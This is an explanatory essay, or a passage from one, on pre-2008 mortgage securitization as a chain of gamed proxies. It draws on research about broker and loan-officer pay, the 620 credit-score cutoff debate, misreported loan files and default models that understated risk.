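# The Mortgage Securitization Chain Before 2008 as a Series of Linked Proxies

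## The parties to a pre-2008 mortgage and what each was paid or judged on

Mortgage securitization is the practice of pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors bonds that are paid from the borrowers' monthly payments. Until the early 1970s, most American lenders instead kept the loans they made. A bank or savings institution lent its deposits to nearby households and held each loan until it was paid off, so the lender that judged the borrower also bore the loss if it judged wrong. By 1998, originators (the lenders and brokers who arrange loans with borrowers) were selling 64 percent of their mortgages, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a report by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to establish the causes of the 2008 crisis.

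The dominant buyers were at first Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government had created to buy mortgages. They set rules for the loans they would take and guaranteed their investors against default. In the 2000s they faced a growing rival in private-label residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which banks and lenders issued without a guarantee from Fannie, Freddie or the government agency Ginnie Mae. Most subprime loans went through this private-label channel. (Subprime roughly means a loan to someone with a poor credit history, though the industry never settled on one definition.) Someone in the channel still had to judge whether borrowers would repay, but willingness and ability to repay are hard to observe, and most of the people judging them expected to pass the loan on before it was clear whether the borrower would repay. They relied instead on proxies,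 which are measurable quantities that stood in for willingness and ability to repay.

### One loan's route in 2006

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows a pool of 3,949 subprime loans, worth $881 million, that the lender New Century Financial made in the second quarter of 2006. This section uses an average loan from that pool as its example. The borrower owes $223,221, has a credit score of 626, has borrowed about 80 percent of the house's value, and spends 42 percent of gross income on debts and housing costs. More likely than not, the loan refinances an older mortgage.

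A credit score is a number, based on a person's record of borrowing and repaying, that ranks their risk of serious repayment trouble over roughly the next two years. The usual one is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. In December 2006, the median score was 618 for subprime borrowers and 733 for prime borrowers (Golding, Green and McManus, 2008, *Imperfect Information and the Housing Finance Crisis*). The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the appraised value of the house. The lower the ratio, the further prices can fall before a foreclosure costs the lender money. Documentation level records how much proof of income the lender asked for. A "full documentation" borrower provided pay slips or tax forms, while at the other extreme the lender accepted a stated income with little or no proof.

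None of these numbers means much alone. In the New Century pool, borrowers with high credit scores tended to have larger loans, higher loan-to-value ratios and less documentation. The pattern was similar in Ashcraft and Schuermann's data on securitized subprime loans across the wider market. The average score rose from 605 in 1999 to 623 in 2006, which by itself would have suggested a slight improvement. Over the same years, however, the average loan-to-value ratio, counting second mortgages, rose from 78.8 to 85.5 percent, and the share of loans with full documentation fell from 68.7 to 57.7 percent.

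The example loan is probably a "2/28", with a fixed rate for two years and a floating, usually higher rate for the remaining 28. On the average terms in the pool, and with market interest rates unchanged, the monthly payment would rise 14 percent in month 25 and another 12 percent in month 31. A borrower who at first spent 40 percent of income on the mortgage would then spend just over 50 percent. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, lenders made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance before the higher payments arrived, which was easy enough while house prices kept rising.

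Many borrowers never met the lender and dealt instead with a broker, an independent agent who earned a fee when the loan closed and usually had no stake in it afterwards. New Century, the lender here, collected fees from the borrower and then a premium from whoever bought the loan. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's illustration, an originator sells $100 million of loans for $102 million and keeps the difference. Specialist lenders like New Century had no deposits, so they borrowed from banks to fund each batch of loans and needed to sell it before they could make many more. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, described the effect in testimony that appears in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*. She said people in the business had once called a loan good if the borrower paid it back, but came to call it good if somebody would buy it.

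A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought the pool. Goldman was the securitizer, or issuer, the firm that buys loans, pools them and sells bonds against the pool. It moved the loans into a trust, a legal shell that owned them and issued the bonds, so that investors would keep their claim even if Goldman or New Century went bankrupt. A securitizer earned fees, plus whatever investors paid for the bonds above face value. It was also supposed to check the loans. Goldman was partly protected by 26 promises from New Century about the loans' quality, such as that none was delinquent. An originator that broke such a promise generally had to buy the loan back, but this protected Goldman only as far as New Century had the capital to do so, and New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. Goldman also disclosed in the prospectus that it expected "a substantial portion" of the loans to be exceptions to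 New Century's own lending guidelines.

The trust sold bonds called tranches, slices of the pool that take losses in a fixed order, each losing money only after the slices below it have lost everything. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave each tranche on sale a credit rating, a letter grade that expresses the agency's opinion of the risk that the bond will fail to pay. Tranches making up 79 percent of the pool got AAA, the highest rating. The agencies did only limited checking of the lender and issuer, and estimated losses by running the pool's characteristics through a model. The issuer paid the agencies, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

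Asset managers bought the bonds for pension funds and other clients. A client who could not follow the manager's strategy in detail would typically set a minimum rating and compare returns with a benchmark or with other managers. Mortgage bonds paid more than corporate bonds with the same letter grade, so a manager who bought them could report higher returns and still meet the minimum rating. The lower tranches were harder to sell. Many went into CDOs (collateralized debt obligations), which pooled tranches from many mortgage deals and cut them into new tranches, some of which were again rated AAA.

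A bank that bought an AAA tranche also had to meet a required capital ratio. This ratio is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank divided by its assets, after the regulator scales each asset by a percentage called a risk weight. The agency's rating helped to set the bond's risk weight, and therefore how much capital the bank had to hold against it.

| Party | Goal it was supposed to serve | What it was paid or judged on | Who used its output next |
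|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Repay the loan | Credit score, loan-to-value ratio, stated or documented income | Broker, lender |
| Broker | Find the borrower a suitable loan | Fee per closed loan | Lender |
| Originator | Lend to people who will repay | Fees, sale price, volume | Securitizer |
| Securitizer | Check the loans and sell sound bonds | Fees, price of the bonds, share rated AAA | Rating agency, investors |
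| Rating agency | Tell investors the risk of default | Fees from the issuer | Asset managers, CDO sponsors, bank regulators |
| CDO sponsor | Spread the risk of lower tranches | Fees, ratings of the new tranches | Rating agency, investors, banks |
| Asset manager | Earn a return at a risk the client accepts | Return against a benchmark, within rating limits | Pension funds and other clients |
| Bank holding the bonds | Stay solvent through losses | Profit, capital ratio | Regulators, depositors, other lenders |
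| Servicer | Collect payments and limit losses | Percentage of the outstanding balance | The trust's investors |

The servicer, the company that collected the monthly payments, was somewhat outside the chain. In this deal the servicer was Ocwen, which was paid 0.5 percent of the balance a year, or about $4.4 million. It earned more the longer a loan stayed on its books, so it had a reason to delay foreclosure whether or not that helped the investors.

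### Goodhart's law

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed of attempts to steer the money supply that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists and others have since broadened the remark to say that a measure tends to lose its relation to the goal once people are rewarded for the measure. Several quite different processes can produce this outcome, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four of them.

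The regressional mechanism arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting hard on the proxy also selects for the noise. A lender that takes only applicants above a cutoff will accept some whose scores overstate their creditworthiness, and these people will default more often than their scores predict.

In the extremal mechanism, optimization pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a default model fitted to borrowers with sizeable down payments may predict defaults poorly for borrowers with none.

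The causal mechanism occurs when a proxy and a goal move together but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy does not change the goal. For example, a borrower added to a stranger's credit card account in good standing gets a higher credit score but no extra income.

The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with its own aims, who learns what scores well on the measure and supplies it. For example, an issuer who knows a rating agency's model can fill a pool with the worst loans that the model treats the same as better ones.

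Only the last of these requires anyone to act strategically. The other three would have operated even if everyone in the mortgage market had been conscientious, so an account that explains the crisis only as "gaming" leaves them out.

### The size of the market, and the dates

The following table uses figures that Ashcraft and Schuermann took from the trade publication *Inside Mortgage Finance*. The private-label totals are the sum of their subprime, jumbo and Alt-A columns. Jumbo loans were too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy. Alt-A loans went to people with good credit scores, but the loans had some other weakness, often missing paperwork.

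| Year | Private-label issuance ($bn) | Subprime lending ($bn) | Subprime share of mortgage lending | Subprime bonds issued as share of subprime lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 241 | 190 | 9% | 46% |
| 2002 | 348 | 231 | 8% | 53% |
| 2003 | 507 | 335 | 9% | 58% |
| 2004 | 755 | 540 | 21% | 67% |
| 2005 | 1,078 | 625 | 23% | 74% |
| 2006 | 1,033 | 600 | 24% | 75% |

The last column is a fair proxy for the share of subprime loans that lenders sold, though it is inexact because bonds usually appear about a quarter after the loans behind them. Ashcraft and Schuermann's paper gives two totals for subprime lending in 2005, $625 billion in one table and $664 billion in another, but the share sold is about three-quarters either way. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010) puts subprime lending in 1990 at $37 billion. Among the rating agencies, Moody's alone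 rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

Subprime's share jumped in 2004. Low interest rates had set off a wave of refinancing by prime borrowers, which peaked in 2003. When it ended, lenders needed new customers to keep their volume up, and *Information Failure and the U.S. Mortgage Crisis* (Levitin and Wachter, 2011) argues that lenders found these customers by lowering their standards. House prices began to fall in 2006, and defaults climbed sharply from 2007. Dozens of specialist lenders failed in the first half of 2007, many because the banks that funded them demanded more collateral. In the week of 9 July, the rating agencies downgraded bonds from almost half of the 2006 subprime deals, including the junior tranches of the New Century pool. Markets for mortgage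 securities seized up in August. The investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. Within ten days in September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG.

### What the linked-proxies reading claims

One way to read this history is as a chain of proxies, in which one party's proxy was the next party's input or target. On this reading, each party gamed its proxy only moderately, and the damage came from the links between them. A broker overstated an income a little, a lender approved a marginal loan, an issuer trimmed the protection beneath a tranche, and an agency accepted a doubtful model result, but none of these alone would have caused losses on the scale that followed. Each party checked the number it received more carefully than the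 loan behind it, so errors accumulated where nobody could see the total, and later parties decided how much risk to take using figures that were already wrong.

Ashcraft and Schuermann give a similar account, but in theirs much of the causation runs backwards along the chain. Clients' rules did not distinguish mortgage bonds from corporate bonds with the same rating, so managers bought mortgage bonds for the extra yield, many of them with little checking. Issuers then had less reason to check lenders, and lenders had less reason to check borrowers, until the rating agencies' opinion was the only constraint left on lending standards. Lenders could then exploit weaknesses in the agencies' models. The sequence is plausible, but Ashcraft and Schuermann presented it as their belief in March 2008 and did not measure how much each step contributed.

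Hellwig (2008), *Systemic Risk in the Financial Sector*, describes a different sort of link, between balance sheets. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses of about $500 billion on $1.1 trillion of subprime and Alt-A securities. Hellwig recalls warnings of $600 to $800 billion in losses at the height of the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, but those losses stayed with the savings institutions and their deposit insurers. He argues that by 2008, unlike in the 1980s, banks had to value their holdings at market prices, so every fall in price reduced their capital and forced them to raise money or shrink. These links explain how a loss spread. The linked-proxies reading is about how the mispricing arose, so evidence for Hellwig's argument does not necessarily support that reading.

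Golden West, a California savings bank, specialized in option ARMs, adjustable-rate loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the shortfall to the debt. It kept these loans on its own books, so it had no securitizer or rating agency to mislead and had a strong reason to care whether borrowers paid. For years its losses were low, but they jumped after another bank, Wachovia, bought it and house prices fell. One lender with an unusual product is limited evidence, but the case suggests that falling house prices could do a good deal of harm without a securitization chain.

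This reading could be wrong. If errors at a single stage account for most of the mispricing, they were not moderate, and the links between stages are secondary. If similar loans that lenders kept did about as badly as the ones they sold, the chain explains less about the defaults, although it might still explain why investors paid so much for the bonds.

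## Lenders paid by volume and the accuracy of loan files

The people who arranged mortgages earned most of their money when a loan closed or soon afterwards. A broker's commission was usually bigger for a bigger loan. Many brokers also earned a yield spread premium, which a lender paid them for bringing in a borrower at a higher interest rate than the lender would have accepted. A broker could therefore earn more by finding the customer a worse deal. Banks' loan officers typically got bonuses that rose with the volume of loans they made.

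Non-bank lenders such as New Century made much of their profit by selling loans. Under gain-on-sale accounting, they recorded the premium the buyer paid, less costs, as profit in the quarter of the sale, although the borrowers might have decades of payments left to make.

A lender kept some risk after selling a loan. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2009), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, report that investors could ask for the right to return loans that became delinquent early, usually within 90 to 120 days of origination. But the payment on a 2/28 loan first rose in month 25, so a borrower who could not afford the higher payment would normally default long after that right had lapsed. By then, the investor's only protection was the lender's promises about the loan's quality.

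*Liar's Loan?*, by the same three economists (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014), uses the complete records of an unnamed mortgage bank that was among the ten biggest US mortgage lenders in 2006. The records cover the 721,767 loans the bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. Brokers who worked on commission for several lenders brought in 72 percent of the loans. Most of the rest came from correspondents, who had long-term and nearly exclusive relationships with the bank. The bank sold more than 85 percent of the loans it made. Its lending grew from about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 to more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006.

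Of the loans from early 2004, 6.7 percent fell more than 60 days behind within their first 18 months, compared with 23.9 percent of those from late 2007. House prices fell in between, so lending standards cannot explain the whole increase.

Loans from commission brokers had delinquency rates 11 to 14 percentage points higher than loans the bank made directly, depending on how much documentation the borrower supplied. About three-quarters of the gap came from characteristics the bank could see in the file, such as lower credit scores and higher loan-to-value ratios. The bank knew these borrowers were riskier, but it accepted them and charged virtually no additional interest on loans that came through brokers. Correspondents' loans also did worse than the bank's own, but the visible characteristics explained nearly all of that difference. Only loans from commission brokers, who had the least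 to lose if the bank was unhappy with them, had a sizeable gap that the file did not explain.

### A bank that switched some loan officers to volume pay

Brokers' loans might do worse because volume pay makes brokers careless, or because weaker borrowers tend to use brokers. To tell which, we could compare how similar lending staff judge similar applicants under different pay. A large US commercial bank happened to create roughly these conditions in 2005, and Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied the results in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*.

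The bank ran a pilot among the loan officers of its small-business unit in New England. One group stayed on fixed salaries, while the other took a cut to 80 percent of its old salary in return for a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how fast the officer reached decisions. An officer lost the bonus if reviewers found unsatisfactory work in more than 5 percent of approvals.

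The bank still had two personnel computer systems from an old merger, and it gave the new plan to the officers on one of them. The assignment was not random, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the two groups' applications or loans in 2004, before the pilot began. Their data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over two years.

Management hoped the officers would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications barely changed. Instead, the officers approved more of the applications they already had, often for more money than the applicant had requested.

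| Outcome | Fixed salary | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 44–51% | 59% |
| Approved loans larger than the applicant requested | about 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Loans 90 days or more behind within a year | 4.2% | 5.2% |

After adjustment for differences between officers and months, volume pay raised the number of loans by 31 percent and their average size by 15 percent, which implies that the bank lent about 50 percent more to much the same stream of applicants. Decisions also came about three days sooner than the usual time of around 40 days.

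The default rate rose only from 4.2 to 5.2 percent, but that is an average over all the loans, including those the officers would have made anyway. If those loans still defaulted at 4.2 percent, the additional ones must have defaulted at about 8.4 percent. This probably overstates how risky the new borrowers were, because Agarwal and Ben-David also found that loans above the requested amount defaulted more often. Some of the extra defaults therefore came from lending too much to people who would have got a loan anyway.

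Approved borrowers had the same credit scores as before, and a model fitted to the bank's 2004 loans predicted the same default rate. Agarwal and Ben-David base their explanation on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything a third party can record and verify, such as a credit score. Soft information is everything else, such as a loan officer's impression of how well a business owner explained a drop in sales. Under volume pay, external credit scores carried nearly twice as much weight in approvals, while the weight of the officer's own risk rating fell by two-thirds, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers seem to have stopped acting on their doubts when the scores were good enough.

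This is partly an argument by elimination, since nobody can observe soft information directly, and anything else missing from the data would look the same. But Agarwal and Ben-David cite an experiment with loan officers at an Indian bank that had a similar outcome. Officers who earned more for volume approved more loans, and loan quality fell.

The bank kept all of these loans on its own books, so volume pay was enough to make lending worse without any securitizer, rating agency or distant investor. The review of officers' work did not prevent this, perhaps because the files looked fine.

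The bank did have a risk department that checked the pilot's results every month. At the beginning of 2006, the department reported that defaults were higher than expected, and management put everyone back on fixed salaries. A lender that had already sold the loans would have had less reason to keep checking and less to lose by doing nothing.

This bank adopted its pay plan in response to nearby competitors that had already introduced performance pay. In a theoretical model by Heider and Inderst (2012), stiffer competition can lead a bank to pay for volume, ignore soft information and lower its standards because that is its best available response to the difficulty of managing its own staff. Volume pay is therefore not necessarily a mistake, although this bank evidently came to think it was.

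### The dispute over the 620 threshold

Because the bank in the pilot sold none of its loans, the experiment leaves open whether the prospect of a sale makes a lender less careful. The best-known attempt to find out is by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*

Since the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised caution about borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that investors in private-label bonds adopted 620 as a rule-of-thumb cutoff, which made a loan to a borrower with a score of 620 easier to sell than one to a borrower with 619. The two borrowers are otherwise almost identical, and the distribution of scores across the population has no break at 620. If loans just above the cutoff did worse than loans just below it, a plausible reason would be that lenders checked them less because they expected to sell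 them.

Keys and colleagues studied more than a million securitized home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point against an average default rate of 5 percent, even though the scores alone would predict fewer defaults.

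Loans with full documentation had a different cutoff, at 600. The number of these loans also doubled at the cutoff, but their default rate did not change. Keys and colleagues interpret this to mean that lenders were neglecting soft information, which matters less when the file contains proof of income.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at 620 but dispute the reason. They point out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac addressed their advice to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of applicants with scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. It did not refuse loans below 620. Lenders that sold to the two companies were contractually required to follow their guidelines. The cutoffs also went into the underwriting software that most of the industry used, including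 for loans that were sold to private-label issuers or kept by the lender. An applicant with a score of 619 was therefore more likely to get a human review, possibly with an interview, than an applicant with 620.

A cutoff of this kind can make sense even for a lender that keeps every loan. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, a fraction x of the applicants with a given score will repay. The lender can investigate an applicant at a fixed cost c, which identifies a future defaulter with probability s. A defaulter repays nothing, so investigating saves (1 − x)s per dollar of loans on average. The lender gains from investigating only if (1 − x)s is greater than c, so it investigates only at scores where x is below 1 − c/s.

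For example, suppose that an investigation costs 1 percent of the loan and catches half of future defaulters. The lender should then investigate only applicants with a default risk above 2 percent. Among applicants just above that risk, it rejects half the future defaulters, so about 1 percent of its loans fail. Among applicants just below it, whom the lender doesn't investigate, about 2 percent fail. The default rate is therefore twice as high for the slightly safer applicants, even though the lender hasn't misbehaved or sold any loans.

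The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sold. If easier sale caused the laxity, that share should jump at 620 along with defaults. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main dataset, because it contained only securitized loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at both 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold.

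Keys and two of his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had pooled two different markets. Loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, they argued, did not follow the 620 purchasing rule, so mixing them with private-label loans hid the jump in sales. The published version of the reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), confines the effect to subprime loans with low documentation. For those loans, they argue, securitization weakened screening through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

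Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They found that 18 percent of the loans small enough for Fannie and Freddie to buy had at some time moved between those companies and private-label owners, so the markets were not really separate. Defaults also jumped without a jump in the share of loans sold among loans bought by Fannie and Freddie, among jumbo loans (which the two companies could not buy), and among loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private-label market had collapsed. They found no economically significant jump at a credit score of 620 in the time it took to sell a loan.

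They also objected to looking at low-documentation loans alone. How much paperwork a lender requires is part of how carefully it screens borrowers, so sorting loans by documentation means sorting them by the thing under study.

Their most telling point may be that the rise in loan sales at 620 seems too small to explain why defaults almost doubled. In the reply's estimates from one lender's data, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from a base of about 12 percent.

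Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument. Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at people just above 620 and that those people defaulted more. This is a fairly pure case of a score replacing judgment. But the cutoff does not show that lenders were less careful because they could sell the loans, except perhaps for low-documentation subprime loans, where the evidence is disputed. It also does not show that securitization was harmless. In the published version of their first paper (2014), Bubb and Kaufman conclude only that the cutoffs cannot be used to learn how securitization affected lenders' screening.

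Even on Keys and colleagues' reading, the effect is modest compared with the rise in defaults during the crisis. Their test compares loans that differed slightly in how easy they were to sell, so it cannot show how many of these loans would have existed if lenders had been unable to sell any.

Jiang and colleagues studied a large mortgage bank, using everything it knew about each borrower. They found weaker screening just above a credit score of 620, mostly on qualities that are hard to observe. Yet the loans the bank sold performed better than the ones it kept.

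They attribute most of this to timing. Months could pass between when a bank made a loan and when it sold it. In that time, buyers could see whether the borrower was paying and what local house prices were doing, and could refuse the worst loans. So the bank may have been careless because it expected to sell, and then had to keep the worst loans. Simply comparing sold and kept loans can therefore give a misleading answer about whether securitization did any damage.

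### False information in the files

The hard information in the pilot seems to have been accurate, and the problem was what the officers ignored. Many mortgage files also contained false information.

Income was the easiest thing to misstate on a low-documentation loan, because the lender did little to verify it. These loans made up 70 percent of lending at the bank Jiang and colleagues studied, compared with 20 percent in a broad commercial database, so the bank is an extreme case. The bank's low-documentation loans had delinquency rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than fully documented loans from the same kind of originator. Differences in the borrowers' recorded characteristics explained almost none of this gap, since those of low-documentation borrowers were just as good.

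To estimate how much borrowers exaggerated, Jiang and colleagues compared the household incomes on loan applications with the average income per person in the same postal code. Fully documented borrowers claimed 3.3 to 3.6 times the local average, while low-documentation borrowers claimed 3.8 to 4.3 times. If low-documentation borrowers actually earned no more relative to their neighbours than fully documented borrowers did, they overstated their incomes by at least 16 to 19 percent on average. The estimate excludes the self-employed, who often have an innocent reason to avoid documentation because their income is hard to prove.

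Higher income went with fewer delinquencies among fully documented borrowers, but higher stated income went with more delinquencies among low-documentation borrowers. This is a stronger failure than the usual statement of Goodhart's law suggests, because the relation between income and delinquency had reversed.

Jiang and colleagues split stated income into the part they could predict from a borrower's characteristics and the part they could not. The unpredicted part, an apparent exaggeration of income, accounted for the reversal. Among low-documentation loans from brokers, a one-standard-deviation increase in this apparent exaggeration was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in delinquency. Including the larger loans and other changes in terms that the exaggeration made possible, the effect was 4 points, about half the gap in delinquency between brokers' fully documented and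 low-documentation loans. The bank charged only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points more interest for low-documentation loans, too little to cover the difference in risk.

Some borrowers apparently overstated their assets as well. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more borrowers reported personal assets just above round numbers than just below them, which should not happen if everyone reports honestly. Borrowers just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20 percent. When the assets were unverified, the difference was more than 40 points. Some borrowers above each threshold must have been honest, so these figures do not isolate the borrowers who misreported.

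Borrowers also had reason to misreport occupancy. Lenders charged less for a mortgage on the borrower's own home than for one on an investment property, and a speculator who has never lived in a house can walk away from it more easily when its price falls. According to Golding and colleagues, the rating agency Fitch reviewed the files of loans that had defaulted early and found that 66 percent of them falsely described the property as owner-occupied. Because the review covered only early defaults, that figure does not measure fraud in the market as a whole.

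Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors about private-label loans with another dataset of the loans' actual characteristics. They looked for properties falsely listed as the borrower's home and for second mortgages that sellers had not reported. Omitting a second mortgage makes the borrower's stake in the house look bigger than it is. Small differences in that stake mattered by 2006, when debts exceeded the value of the house in 28.6 percent of subprime purchase loans, up from 1.6 percent in 2000, according to Golding and colleagues.

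Piskorski and colleagues found false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 percent of loans, and these loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. The false information probably entered the files as the loans passed from lender to investor. This suggests that the firms selling the loans often had the correct information or could have found it, and that borrowers were not the only ones misreporting.

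On these numbers, this kind of misreporting could by itself have raised total defaults by roughly 5 to 10 percent at most, since between 7 and 14 percent of loans would default 70 percent more often than they otherwise would. This limit assumes that the false statement, and not some other trait of the borrowers, caused every additional default. It covers only two kinds of falsehood and leaves out inflated incomes and appraisals.

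In a 2013 working paper, Piskorski and colleagues estimated that these two items alone could force firms to repurchase up to $160 billion of mortgages. They also found misreporting at every reputable firm, and little relation between how much a firm misreported and its top managers' incentives or the quality of its risk management. If pay explains the misreporting, the cause is therefore more likely to be the pay of people below top management, or a practice common to the whole industry, than any particular chief executive's bonus.

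It is less clear whether the falsehoods misled investors. Piskorski and colleagues found no sign that the bonds' prices at issue reflected them. Investors may not have known, or they may have known that some files were false and not cared because they expected rising house prices to cover any losses. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) is closer to the second view. It argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and so probably played no significant role in the crisis. Even if investors' decisions were largely unaffected, the false numbers may still have mattered, since rating agencies and issuers also used them to estimate losses and decide how much protection each tranche needed.

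### The repairs

After the crisis, US regulators tried to change how brokers and loan officers were paid and to make loan files more accurate. Since 2011, federal rules have barred lenders from basing that pay on a mortgage's interest rate or other terms, so a broker can no longer earn more by steering a borrower into a more expensive loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, adopted an ability-to-repay rule that requires lenders to document borrowers' incomes more thoroughly. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida also mention a code of conduct that the federal housing finance regulator and New York's attorney general issued to reduce inflated appraisals. Automated valuations may help too, since Agarwal and Ben-David cite evidence that they were less biased than human ones.

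Georgia and New Jersey had tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2002 and 2003, when they passed laws against predatory lending that required lenders, for certain loans, to have a reasonable belief that the borrower could make the payments. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the states enforced these laws strictly, and soon came back after the laws were gone. They took this as support for their view that ease of sale had caused the jump, assuming that the laws worked by making loans harder to sell.

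Bubb and Kaufman found no effect on the share of loans sold. They argue that the laws could have changed lending at the cutoff directly, because the laws' main purpose was to reduce defaults. If so, this is mild evidence that a rule about ability to repay can change how lenders screen borrowers. But a change in lending around a single credit score does not show how many bad loans such a rule prevents.

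The federal reforms deal better with false files than with volume pay. A lender that has to document income will catch many of the exaggerations that Jiang and colleagues found. But the pay rules still let a lender reward staff for the number of loans they make, or pay them a fixed percentage of the amount lent. A bonus plan like the one in the pilot that Agarwal and Ben-David studied would probably still be legal for home loans. In that pilot, defaults rose by about a quarter even though the credit scores were fine and the officers had checked the applicants' information.

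## Why default models fitted to older loans understated risk

In the small-business pilot that Agarwal and Ben-David studied, a model fitted to the previous year's loans failed to predict the rise in defaults because the approved borrowers looked the same on paper as the previous year's. Rating agencies used similar models to estimate how many mortgages in a pool would fail. If mortgage lenders had also stopped acting on information that wasn't in the loan file, the agencies' estimates would have been too low for the same reason.

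A statistician fits a default model by finding the formula that best matches which past loans defaulted. The usual type, logistic regression, multiplies each characteristic of a loan by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Standard & Poor's model, called LEVELS, and the models at Moody's and Fitch all relied on hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the location of the house.

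The most direct evidence on how such models went wrong comes from Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, the working paper that supplies the numbers below. (Seru and Vig also worked on the study of the 620 threshold.) The later journal article of the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reaches the same main conclusion but presents lenders as less passive. There, lenders have a reason to make loans that look good on whatever investors can see, even if other facts point to a weaker borrower.

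### How the same score came to mean a riskier borrower

In Rajan and colleagues' theory, a lender gets hard information about each applicant for free and can pay for soft information, such as whether the applicant's job is about to end or whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Soft information would rarely change the decision on strong or hopeless applicants, so the lender pays for it only when an applicant falls in between and the lender is likely to keep the loan. An investor who buys the loan sees only the hard information and the interest rate. The lender cannot prove that it looked any further, so all loans with the same hard information and the same rate sell for the same price.

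For example, suppose lenders A and B each get 1,000 applications from people with a credit score of 610. In each group, 800 people have a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and the other 200, whose jobs are shaky, have a 40 percent chance. A repaid loan earns $10,000 after funding costs, and a default loses $50,000. On average, a loan to a steady borrower gains $4,000 and a loan to a shaky one loses $14,000. An interview costs $1,000 and reveals whether the applicant is steady or shaky.

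Lender A keeps its loans. Interviewing every applicant costs $1 million and avoids $2.8 million of losses, so it does the interviews and lends only to the 800 steady applicants.

Lender B sells all its loans. If buyers believed that B interviewed applicants, they would pay $4,000 more than the amount lent for each loan, and B could collect the same premium on loans to the 200 shaky borrowers. Buyers can work this out, so they pay a premium of only $400, the average gain across all 1,000 applicants. Interviewing applicants would not raise that premium, so B skips the interviews and lends to everybody.

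| | Lender A (keeps its loans) | Lender B (sells its loans) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 800 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 80 | 160 |
| Default rate at a score of 610 | 10% | 16% |

A model fitted to A's loans will predict a 10 percent default rate for B's, which is 6 points too low, even though the credit scores are accurate and nobody has lied.

With these numbers, if buyers are still paying the $4,000 premium, a lender gains by dropping the interviews once it expects to sell more than half of its loans. Rajan and colleagues prove more generally that lenders collect soft information only while the share of loans they sell stays below some threshold.

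The investors in this theory know that lenders have stopped checking, and they adjust what they pay accordingly. The theory explains why a formula based on old loans would fail, but not whether real investors and rating agencies trusted such a formula.

### Testing the theory on subprime loans

Rajan and colleagues used data on about 2.9 million subprime home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2006, all of which ended up in private-label bonds. They treat the years up to 2000 as a period of low securitization. Lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans on average in those years, and about 70 percent from 2001.

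If lenders had stopped using soft information, borrowers with the same file should have started to get the same interest rate. This is roughly what happened. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. The theory predicts this difference, because soft information should matter most for borrowers with low scores.

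The narrowing spread of interest rates also counts against the explanation that securitization only lowered lenders' funding costs, making loans to riskier borrowers profitable. In that case, lenders should still have charged riskier borrowers more, and the spread would have widened.

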